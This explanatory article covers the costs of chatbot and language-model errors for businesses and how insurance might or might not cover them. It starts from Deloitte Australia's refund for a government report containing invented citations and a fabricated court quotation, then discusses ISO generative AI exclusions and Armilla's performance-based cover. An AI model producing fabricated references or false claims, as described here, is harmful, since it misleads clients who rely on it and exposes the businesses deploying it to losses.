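In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee for a government report. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report, which reviewed the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version that disclosed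 its use of a language model. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte's staff had used a model to help with work they then sold as their own. No member of the public had provoked a chatbot, and the government had never talked to one. Checking each reference would have taken little time given the price of the report, and a client who pays for expert research can reasonably expect those checks.

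The refund is the only cost known with confidence. Deloitte also had to correct the report and may have lost later contracts. An event study could not estimate these other costs because Deloitte, a private partnership, has no traded shares.

Companies seem to incur such practical costs often. In a survey by the consultancy EY of 975 executives at companies with annual sales above $1 billion, nearly every company that had introduced AI had lost some money through it. According to Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025), common causes included flawed outputs and failures to comply with rules, while reputational damage and legal problems were less frequent. EY advises companies on managing such risks, so it benefits if executives take them seriously. A reported loss could also be as small as the cost of a few days of extra work.

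Companies emphasise a different danger when they address investors. Mondaq's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* reports that 38% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, cite reputational risk from AI, more than any other AI risk. This need not contradict the survey, because companies warn investors about what might happen, and a rare scandal could cost more than many small corrections. Executives can also see what it costs to redo work, but they can't see which customers left because of a screenshot of a chatbot's bad output.

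### Which insurance policy might pay

Businesses buy separate insurance policies for separate kinds of loss. If no AI exclusion applies, a typical American company might look for cover as follows.

| Loss | Policy that might respond | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot falsely accuses another business of fraud | General liability, which usually covers defamation | The insurer may dispute cover for a company whose business is publishing or search |
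| A user follows bad advice and is injured | General liability | The policy may exclude professional advice |
| A client receives a report with invented references | Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | Many policies do not reimburse the company's own fee |
| Shareholders sue after a price fall | Directors' and officers' liability | The policy pays for the lawsuit, not the lost market value |
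| Customers leave after an offensive reply | Often none | Nobody has made a claim against the company |

Losses from small errors may also fall below the deductible, the amount the company pays itself. Suppose the bicycle shop's chatbot promises 200 customers a refund of $30 each that the shop does not owe, and the shop honours the promise, losing $6,000. With a $5,000 deductible for each claim, the insurer pays nothing if it treats each refund as a separate claim and at most $1,000 if it treats them all as one. Even then it may pay nothing, because the shop chose to honour a promise it could have disputed.

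### Exclusions for generative AI

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause that removes much of the cover in the table's first two rows. ISO, which drafts policy wording for the industry, offers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, as Recamara (2026) reports in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*. One version excludes injury, property damage and defamation that arise out of generative AI, and a narrower one removes only the part of the policy that includes defamation.

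Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force by August. The following month, Rosanes (2026) warned in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that businesses using generative AI in any part of their work might have gaps in their cover that their brokers had not noticed. The count shows that insurers use the exclusion, but not what share of businesses it affects.

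In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that the exclusions were spreading through professional liability policies as well as general liability ones. Professional liability policies are the most likely to cover an error such as Deloitte's. Most of the affected businesses had not checked their policies.

Many other policies do not mention AI. A think tank found that the market was split, with no clear standard, and warned that this silence could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). If a policy covers negligent advice without restricting how the company produced it, the company still has a good argument that advice from a chatbot is covered. But it may have to make that argument in court, after it has already lost the money.

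An exclusion can be just as uncertain. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new clauses and points out that AI now helps with tasks from drafting marketing material to screening job applicants. Suppose a language model drafts an advertisement for the bicycle shop, an employee adds a false claim about a competitor while rewriting it, and the competitor sues. Whether the exclusion applies could depend on how close a connection the court requires between the lawsuit and generative AI.

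Insurance coverage could also depend on the type of chatbot. Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot's answer whether or not a language model generated it, but an insurer would need to know whether one did before applying an exclusion for generative AI. A company that keeps no record of how its chatbot produced a reply might struggle to show that the exclusion does not apply.

### Policies that cover chatbot errors

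Some insurers see these gaps as a business opportunity. In May 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace for specialist insurance, began to offer cover through Armilla, a Canadian start-up, for losses from poorly performing AI tools. The policy can pay damages and legal costs if a customer or another third party sues over an error.

Armilla first assesses the AI system to establish how well it should perform. The policy can then pay if performance falls below that level, for example if a chatbot that used to answer 95% of questions correctly manages only 85%. With 10,000 questions a month, the number of wrong answers would rise from 500 to 1,500. A company that wants this kind of cover therefore needs to measure accuracy before and after a problem, using test questions with known answers, and to record each change to the system.

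The condition limits what the policy is worth. A chatbot with the expected 95% accuracy still makes 500 errors a month, and one of them could be disastrous for a customer. A buyer should check whether the insurer would pay for a single error or only after overall accuracy declines.

Rosanes reported in August 2026 that no "admitted" insurance product replaced the cover that the standard exclusions remove. Admitted insurers are licensed by an American state and usually have to file their policies with its regulator. If one fails, a state fund pays many of its customers' claims. Businesses can legally buy cover from other insurers, including many at Lloyd's, but state funds generally don't protect those policies.

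Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because they do not know how often chatbots cause expensive claims. If one customer in 200 makes a $500,000 claim each year, an insurer must charge each customer $2,500 a year to cover the claims, before its own expenses. If the rate is one in 50, it must charge $10,000. Insurers cannot work out the rate from collections of news stories, because these leave out the chatbots that caused no claim.

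Claims may also arrive together. An insurer can plan for five unrelated claims a year from 1,000 customers. But if all 1,000 use the same language model and an update makes it worse, hundreds could claim at once. An insurer can reduce this risk by limiting how many customers it covers that use the same model, or requiring customers to test each update before using it.
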